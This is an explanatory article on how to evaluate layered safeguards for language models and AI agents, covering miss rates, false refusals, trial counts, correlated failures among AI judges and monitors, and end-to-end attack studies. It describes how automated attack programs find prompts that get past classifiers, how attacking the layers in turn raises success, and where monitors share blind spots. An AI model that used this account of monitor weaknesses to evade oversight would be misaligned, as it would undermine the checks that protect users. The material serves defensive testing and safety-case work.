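Logs from a deployed stack are a poor substitute for a test. The system usually stops once one layer blocks a request, so the logs don't record what later layers would have done. Testers can avoid this by running every layer on every test request, even after another layer has blocked it. Jing and colleagues stored each reviewer's decisions, so they could compare fifteen sequences of reviewers without rerunning the models. Bayoumi and colleagues also graded the answers that their output check had suppressed. On Qwen, 55 of the 300 requests would have produced a harmful answer without the check, and 29 did with it, so the check missed 53%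 of the harmful answers that reached it. On Llama, it missed 12 of 18.

### The run with no safeguards

A system can have a very low attack success rate even if the layer under test stops nothing. Bayoumi and colleagues also tried two other well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but dropped them because the undefended models gave harmful answers only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time. If a company added a new filter and correctly reported a 0.7% attack success rate on AdvBench, the filter might still have done nothing. The company would have to repeat the test with the filter off to find out.

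The research organization FAR.AI argues more broadly for such baselines in its position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) and in a shorter version by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). If a company tests only the protected model, good results may just mean that the model lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and the safeguards might then fail on a more capable successor. The company also would not know how much harm could follow if somebody got around the safeguards. If it tests only the unprotected model, it learns how bad a failure could be but not how likely a failure is.

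Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

- GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly and complied with half of the dangerous requests.
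- OpenAI's o1 knew about as much but complied with fewer than 15%.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the mild questions correctly.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similarly low compliance rate and answered 55% correctly.

An attacker who defeated o1's safeguards would get better answers than one who defeated Gemini's, so o1 depends much more on its safeguards, even though the two models look equally safe when judged by compliance alone. The models are old now, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal evaluation.

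"No safeguards" can refer to two baselines. One is the ordinary model with its filters switched off, which still refuses many requests because of its training. The other is a "helpful-only" model, a variant that lacks some or all of this tendency to refuse. To measure a classifier, testers should compare the system with and without it, changing nothing else. To measure refusal training, they need a helpful-only model. Comparing the full stack with a helpful-only model shows the combined effect of all the layers, so a developer can't credit the whole improvement to the classifier.

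### Why false refusals belong beside misses

A filter that blocks every request has a miss rate of zero. A miss rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the layer blocks.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured false refusals on 250 safe prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. Their layered defense raised the rate from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals, because the test prompts are designed to provoke them. Against the ten-attempt attacker on Qwen, the safety reminder reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each point of added false refusals, while the full layered defense reduced it by only 2.9. The check on the answer caused only 16 of the layered defense's 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of its 64 on Llama, although it provided most of the defense's advantage over a single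 input layer. A developer with these figures would probably keep the check and reconsider the changes to the prompt.

Whether an added layer is worthwhile depends on which layers are already in place. In tests by Jing and colleagues, adding the larger Qwen3.5-27B after Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and rejected eight lawful requests. Adding Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B removed the single remaining wrong approval but rejected 171 lawful requests.

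False refusals can also reveal a broken layer. In another of their experiments, Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its decisions in a set structure. None of the 80 forbidden actions got through, but the model had correctly denied only 22. Its output for the other 58 was unreadable, so the system blocked those actions by default. When software forced the output into a valid format, the miss rate stayed at zero, but the number of lawful actions the model allowed rose from 10 out of 80 to 71.

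When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false refusal rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with a 1% false refusal rate blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one that arrives. A company may respond by loosening the threshold, which invalidates the miss rate in its safety case. Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may also switch a guardrail off or grant an agent broader permissions.

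### How many trials a claim needs

If a layer's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to claim a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence.

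When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts supports an upper limit of 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time. Medical researchers have a similar problem with complications not yet seen, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from 1995 to report an upper limit for them.

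Measuring conditional miss rates takes far more data, because only requests that the first layer missed count as trials. To show that B misses fewer than 1% of the requests that get past A, testers need about 300 such requests, and B has to stop them all. They must therefore start with about 3,000 harmful requests if A misses 10% of them, or about 30,000 if A misses 1%.

These figures assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families of near-copies. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the family size and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a family. With families of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones.

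Human red-teaming raises a similar difficulty. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial. Kaur shows that one campaign can still be good evidence if the red team is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. If a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team would break the acceptable one 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. To estimate how often the team would break an unsafe system, the developer has to let it attack a system known to be unsafe. The version with no safeguards may work for this.

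The same prompt can also get different results on different runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled Llama 3.1 8B 20 times per prompt and found that a single run agreed with the majority result 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three runs. Even the majority result can mislead in a safety case, because a request that succeeds once in 20 tries counts as refused, yet an attacker can keep resending it. The guardrails that Jing and colleagues tested varied even more. When asked for a plain decision on the same 80 forbidden actions in three runs, Qwen3.5-9B let through 3, 0 and 14.

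A confidence limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Kaur points out that a perfect score on one kind of prompt puts no limit on failures with another kind, unless the developer can argue that the two are related. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Results may not carry over between models either. In the study by Bayoumi and colleagues, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when replayed once against Llama behind the same defense. A safety case that reports no misses in 3,000 trials should therefore name the attackers, model version and threshold to which the 0.1% limit applies.

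### Whether outsiders can tell which layer failed

All these measurements require switching layers on and off or reading their verdicts. Most outside researchers can only send a request and see the response. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to find the weak layers of commercial systems with only this access.

The Four-Checkpoint study, published in February 2026, divides a system's defenses into four checkpoints, according to whether they examine the request or the answer and whether they look for harmful wording or harmful intent. It tests them with 13 ways of altering a request, each designed to target one checkpoint. Applying these to 81 harmful requests gave 1,104 tests per model for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 3,312 in total.

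They graded each response on a four-step scale: full refusal, a partial leak, a leak of most of the requested information, or full compliance. The binary success rate counts only full compliance. The weighted rate is the average score when the four steps count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table gives the binary rate first and the weighted rate second.

| Target of the altered request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
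|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Wording of the request | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Intent of the request | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Intent of the answer | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Overall, the binary rate was 22.6% and the weighted rate 52.7%. The weighted rate is an average severity score, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The equal steps between grades are also a choice, since three partial leaks may be much less dangerous than one complete set of instructions. But the binary rate understates leaks regardless of the weights, because about 42% of all responses gave away most of the requested information without counting as a success. Counting them as successes would have raised the binary rate to about 64%.

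The grading has some weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses, including its own, and agreed with human labels on 91 of 100. The researchers repeated a sample of tests ten times, found that 92% of the results stayed within one step on the scale, and then ran most tests only once. This consistency supports the weighted rate more than the binary rate, because a single step can separate a "safe" leak from full compliance.

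The table seems to show that the systems check requests better than answers, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the output stage is the weakest. The evidence for this is thin. Requests aimed at the answer checkpoints also disguised their intent, so their success rates combine at least two effects. The researchers acknowledge this and call their four checkpoints "a useful abstraction rather than a claim about internal architecture." They do not know which filters the companies used. A company might apply its strictest classifiers only to weapons, and four of the 81 requests came from the category that covers weapons. If no output filter examined the answers to the other 77, the high rates in the last two rows would not measure a filter's miss rate.

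An outsider usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, and so can't count what any one layer stopped. If the system gives a harmful answer, the outsider knows that every layer in its path missed it, but not which layers those were. The table shows attack success rates for whole systems against five kinds of request. These rates can suggest where a developer should look, but they can't be used to work out a layer's miss rate or conditional miss rate.

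Testers with more access can do much better. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave British and American government testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with details of the safeguard architecture and direct access to the classifiers' scores. OpenAI has had outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology test its models with and without safety mitigations. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute helpful-only models and agreed to disable selected mitigations, which would let the institute compare the stack with and without a given layer. Anthropic's account describes several weaknesses the government testers found, but it gives no miss rate for any layer.

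## Measuring how often layers fail together

A developer can measure how often two layers both miss by running them on the same harmful cases, without assuming anything about whether their failures are independent. Good layers rarely miss together, however, so the joint miss rate is hard to estimate precisely. It can also change depending on which cases are used.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

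As the example of classifiers A and B showed, the joint miss rate J is one layer's miss rate, p₁, times the second layer's conditional miss rate, c:

J = p₁ × c

The multiplication argument replaces c with p₂, the second layer's miss rate on all harmful cases.

Another form of the equation shows how dependence pushes J away from the simple product. Give each layer a score of 1 for every case it misses and 0 for every case it stops. The average scores are p₁ and p₂. If you multiply the two scores for each case, the result is 1 only when both layers missed it, so the average of these products is J. The gap J − p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two scores. Dividing it by their standard deviations, √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), gives their correlation, known as φ (phi). Solving for J gives

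J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If φ is zero, the layers fail independently, and the rate at which both fail is the product of their individual failure rates. A positive φ means they tend to miss the same cases, and a negative φ means each tends to catch what the other misses. For classifiers A and B, φ is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44.

The better the layers are, the more a small correlation matters. If two layers each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, 0.01% of cases get past both. If the misses have a correlation φ of 0.1, about 0.11% do, eleven times as many. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a small common cause can account for most of the joint failures of two good barriers.

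Unequal miss rates limit how large φ can be. It reaches 1 only when two layers miss exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one misses more than the other. When p₁ is the smaller rate, the maximum is

φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of error rates of 5% and 10%. The joint error rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% at worst. In the worst case, φ is only 0.69, which might look like a moderate correlation even though the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses. Testers should therefore report φ alongside the maximum value possible for the given error rates.

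Both formulas for J need results on the same cases. If testers try one set of prompts on an input classifier and another set on an output classifier, they learn p₁ and p₂ but nothing about φ. Red-teaming makes this mistake easy, because attackers often write one prompt to beat the first layer and a different prompt, with the same harmful goal, to beat the second. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, success with both prompts shows that attackers can reach the goal past either layer alone. There may be no single prompt that gets past both. (An earlier version of their study of a seven-layer stack blurred this distinction.)

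*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that with three or more layers, even a full set of pairwise correlations does not determine how often all the layers fail together. If three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 cases, and each pair has 50 of those misses in common, all three could miss the same case anywhere from 0 to 50 times. The developer therefore has to count the triple misses directly.

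### A study of gates for AI agents

AI agents act through software tools, and one bad tool call can delete a production database or publish a password. Many deployments therefore use gates, which check each proposed action before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether different kinds of gates fail independently.

The test set had 1,119 labeled actions: 560 to block, 379 to allow and 180 that called for a warning. Yang counted misses only on the 560 actions to block. Five layers judged every action. One was a set of 174 rules that searched the action's text for suspicious patterns without using AI. The other four were ordinary chat models asked for a verdict: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. These AI judges did not see the written description attached to each action, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed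 the correct verdict.

Two pairs of layers show the main result.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying the miss rates is almost exactly right for the rule layer and Opus, but it underestimates how often the two judges, Haiku and Opus, fail together by a factor of nearly five. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions. If they had failed independently, about six actions would have got past both, but 29 did. Opus therefore missed 29 of the 59 actions that got past Haiku, a conditional miss rate of 49% compared with the 10.5% expected under independence. In the other formula, φ is (0.0518 − 0.0111) / (0.105 × 0.895), or about 0.43.

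Opus stops half of what gets past Haiku, so a developer with only Haiku would gain by adding Opus, but far less than one would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

All six pairs of judges had a statistically significant positive correlation, but none of the four pairs made up of the rule layer and a judge did.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers." This is the number of independent layers, each as good as the average layer in the stack, that would produce the joint miss rate the testers observed. The formula is

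n = ln J / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, g is √(p₁p₂). For Haiku and Opus, n is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105, or 1.32, so the two judges together do the work of about one and a third independent judges. The rule layer and Opus come to 2.06, slightly above two because they missed together a little less often than multiplication predicts.

The measure has a floor, the value it takes when the better layer's misses are all among the other layer's misses:

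floor = ln p_min / ln g

Here p_min is the lowest miss rate in the stack. If the layers have equal miss rates, the floor is 1. The floor rises as the rates move apart, and a high floor can make a nearly useless layer look independent. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the harmful actions. Its pairs with the judges scored 1.91 to 1.97, close to full independence, but their floors were already 1.83 to 1.88. To allow for this, the study also reports where each stack falls on a scale from 0 at its floor to 1 at full independence.

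Each layer could also refer an action to a human reviewer. The table above counts a referral as a catch. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, all four judges together were worth only 1.65, and the rule layer with one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09. On the 0-to-1 scale, the judge pairs scored 0.08 to 0.33 and the rule-judge pairs scored 0.86 to 1.10.

### What an added layer contributes

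The count of equivalent layers deliberately ignores how accurate the layers are, so a stack can have a high count and still be unsafe. The count also doesn't show what each layer adds. With referrals counted as misses, the three Anthropic judges together missed 32 harmful actions. Adding the rule layer would have caught 28 of those, and adding GPT-5.5 would have caught 13. GPT-5.5 had a lower miss rate on its own than the rule layer, so choosing the next layer by individual miss rate would have led to the one that caught fewer of the missed actions.

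Improving a layer may not help the stack either. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems to the rule layer, which reduced its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but no group of three judges had missed any of the actions the pack newly caught. Most of these actions came from one collection, and all four judges had already stopped every one of those. The improvement even lowered the number of equivalent layers for the pairs that included the rule layer, because it removed only misses that a judge would have covered. Other rule packs might do better, since this result comes from one pack and mostly from one collection.

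The rule layer's good overall figures also depend on where the test cases came from. Of the three collections of actions, developers had tuned the rules on one and added new rules for another when a case exposed a gap. The rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these. The third collection covered areas the default rules weren't written for, such as cloud identity and software supply chains. There the layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. Even if those misses were fully independent of a judge's, the rules would catch only about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

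### Human review and changing models

GPT-5.5's miss rate depends most on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch, because it referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers referred between 2 and 17. If referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions and was easily the best judge. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8%, not much better than Opus at 10.9%.

Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed:

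- GPT-5.5 went from being the most accurate judge by far to an ordinary one.
- Its correlation with the other judges rose from between 0.15 and 0.25 to at least 0.33, so it no longer looked unusually independent.
- Its value as a fourth judge fell from 21 extra catches to 13, because eight had been referrals.
- The apparent advantage of pairing it with a judge from another company shrank by half.
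- On one collection, stacks with the rule layer went from beating two-judge stacks in 6 of 12 comparisons to beating them in all 12.

In some of these cases, the advantage halved rather than reversed, but in every case, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. Whether referrals should count depends on whether a competent person reviews them in time, and the study had no human reviewers. A developer that claims credit for referrals should treat human review as another layer and measure its misses too.

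The AI judges also changed during the test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those only a field in the log showed the switch. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection but only 32% in the collection used for tuning, so the substitution was not random. A developer without such a log could attribute one model's misses to another.

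When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Anthropic models, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, mostly because the version was different, but the dependence between layers barely changed. The judges still failed together, and the rule layer's failures still showed no detectable correlation with theirs.

### Why the study did not establish independence

Only seven harmful actions got past both the rule layer and Opus, so the exact 95% confidence interval for their joint miss rate is wide, from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The best estimate agrees with the rate we would expect from multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates, but a cautious safety case would have to use 2.6%, which is nearly twice that rate.

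Finding no significant correlation is also weak evidence of independence, because a small test will miss a modest correlation. Yang therefore ran an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any dependence larger than a stated size. The test measured dependence with an odds ratio, which here is the odds that the rules miss an action the judge also missed, divided by the odds that they miss an action the judge caught. It equals 1 under independence. A pair of layers passed only if its whole 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2. For the rule layer and Opus, an odds ratio of 2 would raise the joint miss rate from 1.4% to about 2.3%.

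None of the four pairs passed. For three of them, the sample was too small to pass even if the layers were independent. The fourth, the rules with Sonnet, had an interval from 0.36 to 1.35 and failed only because the lower end was too low, which would mean the layers fail together less often than independent ones. A safety case only needs to rule out layers failing together more often than independent ones. By that standard, the pairs with Opus and Sonnet look better, with upper limits of 1.79 and 1.35, although these limits aren't adjusted for testing four pairs at once.

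A looser standard, φ below 0.30, was not useful. All four rule pairs met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, despite their odds ratio of 8.5. With referrals counted as catches, GPT-5.5 missed so few actions that φ for this pair could not exceed 0.27, however dependent the two judges were.

It is also unclear why the judges failed together. Some actions may simply be hard for any judge. Imagine 1,000 cases of which 100 are hard, and two layers that each miss 60% of the hard cases and 5% of the others. Within each group the layers fail independently. Each layer's overall miss rate is 10.5%, the same as Haiku's and Opus's, but together they miss 3.8% of cases instead of 1.1%. (Researchers showed in the 1980s that varying difficulty can make separately written programs fail together in this way.)

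To estimate how much difficulty contributed, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair got it wrong, then compared actions of similar difficulty. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess joint failures if referrals counted as catches and 61.8% if they counted as misses. Including the rule layer in the score reduced these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. The data don't show which score is right, and the unexplained excess is not proof that the judges share a flaw.

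The cause of the dependence matters for predicting the joint miss rate on other actions, though it doesn't change the rate on these 560. If hard cases explain most of the dependence, the joint miss rate will rise wherever hard cases are more common. Yang found signs of this on 558 risky pieces of code collected by a different team. Every layer missed most of them. The rule pairs, which were nearly independent in the main test, scored only 0.43 to 0.49 on the scale from full dependence to independence, though their order relative to the judge pairs stayed the same.

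Finally, nobody in the study tried to beat the gates. People wrote the actions in advance, or had an AI model write them, and no attacker saw a verdict and tried again. A real attacker who gets past one layer will keep looking for an action that gets past both, so Yang warns against treating a score near two as protection against such an attacker.

### Judges from different companies

Using a second judge from a different company did little to reduce dependence in this study. Yang ran a DeepSeek model as a judge on 431 of the harmful actions. With referrals counted as misses, pairing it with any of the OpenAI or Anthropic judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Anthropic judges. Pairing it with the rule layer was worth 1.83.

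General research on language models gives reasons to expect this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This agreement rate differs from φ, which depends on whether two models are wrong on the same questions, regardless of which wrong answers they choose.

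Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and still found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

The same problem affects more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 general response pairs, the models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 response pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. In a wider group of frontier judges, the average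 correlation on the general data was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

Larger panels also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about the logical relation between two sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli measures the panel's effective size with the Kish formula, k / (1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. With nine judges and an average φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

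That figure suits a panel that votes, but in many safety stacks a single objection is enough to block a request, and the danger is that no layer objects. By Yang's measure, Kohli's nine judges would be worth about 2.6 layers. The studies also differ on the role of difficulty. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, while Yang used the errors of other layers, and what is hard for AI models may not be hard for people.

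One way to find more independent judges is to mix strong and weak ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between frontier judges and smaller open-weight ones. The cap on φ explains some of that drop, but the cap is about 0.49 at the two groups' average error rates of 11% and 34%, so most of the drop is real. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. In a stack where any layer can block, weak judges would instead cause false refusals.

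Gorbett and colleagues show that lowering the correlation between models may do little to reduce how often they fail together. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on a rule about families or companies.

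They also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Testers ask two models about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. This could help a developer that has plenty of real traffic but few labels. Because the method finds only errors in which the models contradict themselves, it gives a minimum for the joint failure rate rather than the maximum that a safety case needs.

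### Layers that work differently

The rule layer's results suggest choosing layers that work in different ways, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides some support for this among AI safeguards as well. It compares separate classifier models with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also reduced attack success more than combining two separate classifiers. The correlations cover scores on all the test conversations, so they don't give φ for misses alone.

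Layers that use different mechanisms can still fail together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested one of the most common combinations, a model trained to refuse harmful requests with a monitor in front of it. The test used 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings with the same intent, and seven monitors, including two probes. In the wording that the model, Gemma 4 31B, answered most often, a monitor called Qwen3Guard missed 45% of the requests the model refused and 74% of those it answered. The 74% is the monitor's conditional miss rate. All seven monitors missed a larger share of the requests the model answered than of those it refused, and the gap was wider for the probes than for most of the text-based monitors. This test also had no attacker adapting to the defenses.

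Karne also tested the monitors in pairs, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed together more often than they would if their misses were independent. Most of the apparent benefit of adding a second monitor came from flagging more harmless requests. Of 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest wording but answered in another, the best single monitor missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But each monitor was set to flag 1% of harmless requests, and the pair together flagged 1.8%. When Karne loosened the best single monitor to flag 1.8% as well, it missed only 116.

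## Testing the whole stack and comparing it with its parts

Testing layers in pairs leaves out two features of a deployed stack. The layers run in sequence, so one can change what the next receives, and an attacker can keep trying until something gets past all of them. An end-to-end test covers both because testers attack the assembled system. But a good end-to-end result can mislead a reviewer if, for example, one layer stops nearly all the attacks.

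### A study of seven safeguards

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, August 2026) compares a stack of seven safeguards with its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed later revised it as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and several of the main results changed.

For the revision, the researchers put the same seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small open models from 2023 that are far weaker than today's frontier models. The test set contains 100 harmful behaviors, which a model should refuse to help with, and 100 matching harmless requests. For each harmful behavior, an automated attack program searched for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and obtain a harmful answer. The researchers ran every search three times, so each attack success rate comes from 300 attempts.

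The table shows Vicuna's results with one safeguard switched on at a time. It includes results from a second attack program, which worked differently and tried far fewer prompts.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, first program | Attack success, second program | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model rates as improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
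| Token filter | Blocks requests made of statistically unusual word fragments | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal activity near the start of the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads the model's internal activity halfway through the network | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Classifier | A separate model checks the request and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that make the model readier to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
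| Majority vote | The model answers several altered copies of the request, and the system returns an answer from the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |

Against the first program, the classifier stopped almost everything and the majority vote helped a little. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference. (Vicuna refuses 8% of the harmless requests without any safeguards, so the two filters added no false refusals of their own.)

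Alotaibi and colleagues measured three different quantities:

1. whether the same behaviors get past each layer when the program attacks the layers separately, possibly with a different prompt for each layer;
2. whether the layers fail on the same input, which the researchers tested by running identical prompts through every layer;
3. how often the program succeeds against the assembled stack.

A developer can't measure the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that get past every layer, by attacking each layer separately. Even a correct joint miss rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't predict how the whole stack will perform, because an attacker facing that stack would write new prompts.

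### What an end-to-end figure leaves out

When the first program attacked all seven layers together, it succeeded on 7 of 300 attempts, or about 2%. Against the classifier alone, it succeeded on 9 of 300, or 3%. The difference of two successes could easily be chance, so the test gives little evidence that the other six layers helped. Even if those six layers had been perfect, they could have prevented only nine successes, so the test could have shown only a small benefit.

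Without the classifier, the six remaining layers let through 57% of attempts, compared with 2% for the full stack. An end-to-end test of the full stack can't reveal this dependence on one layer. A safety case that reported the 2% next to a list of seven layers would suggest that the protection was spread among them, when nearly all of it came from the classifier. If a faulty update or a new kind of attack disabled the classifier, the attack success rate could rise from 2% to more than half.

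The classifier's own figure depends heavily on the attacker. The second program got past it on 19% of attempts, and 55 attempts succeeded only for that program, compared with six only for the first. The second program tried a median of 24 prompts per behavior and the first tried 720, so a larger budget can't explain the second program's better results.

The refusal prompt, by contrast, was useless against the first program but reduced the second program's success from 22% to 7%, the best result of any layer. A developer who had tested only with the first program might have kept the classifier and removed the refusal prompt to avoid its many false refusals. The study reports the second program's results for single layers only, so the stack's 2% applies only to the first program. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), measured attack success against a pipeline rose from 0%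 to 71% when the researchers targeted its layers in turn.

### Layers that change nothing

To find out whether layers fail on the same input, the researchers collected the 800 final prompts from one round of searches against each of the seven safeguards and against the unprotected model. They then ran every prompt through every layer and through the unprotected model.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts. Their failures had a correlation φ of exactly 1 because both layers passed every prompt to the model, not because they shared the serious weakness that such a value would normally suggest. Each layer's failures also had a φ of 1 with the failures recorded when no safeguard was used. The token filter blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30 and the classifier 786.

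A high φ can therefore mean that two layers share a blind spot or that neither has any effect. Running the same prompts through the unprotected model distinguishes the two cases and takes little extra work, and Alotaibi and colleagues recommend that testers always do so.

This comparison also identifies layers that block many prompts but add little protection. With Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but its results matched the unprotected model's almost perfectly (φ = 0.97) because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, so a developer who chose the layer that blocked more prompts would have gotten less protection.

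The same-input results come from a single round of attacks, so nobody knows how much they would vary between rounds. But the results for layers that change almost nothing are unlikely to vary much.

### The control for repeatability

The first version of the study found that every measurable pair of layers tended to fail on the same behaviors, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75, a range Yang quotes in the study of gates for AI agents. The revised version has a control that makes this range much harder to interpret.

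As a control, the researchers attacked the unprotected Vicuna model three times and compared the runs. Shared weaknesses between safeguards could not have linked these results, yet the average φ was 0.62 because the attack tended to succeed on the same behaviors each time. The six layers other than the classifier form 15 pairs, with φ values from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair clearly exceeded the control, since the highest value was only 0.026 above the control's average, while the control's own three values differed by as much as 0.094.

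Most of the correlation seems to come from differences between behaviors, since some harmful answers are easier than others to obtain from Vicuna. When the researchers adjusted for how often attacks on the unprotected model succeeded for each behavior, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

The layers' φ values are close to 0.6, so these results do not show that the layers are independent. If two layers fail together because some behaviors are easy to obtain, an attacker still gets those behaviors past both. The control only keeps a developer from concluding that the two layers share a design flaw.

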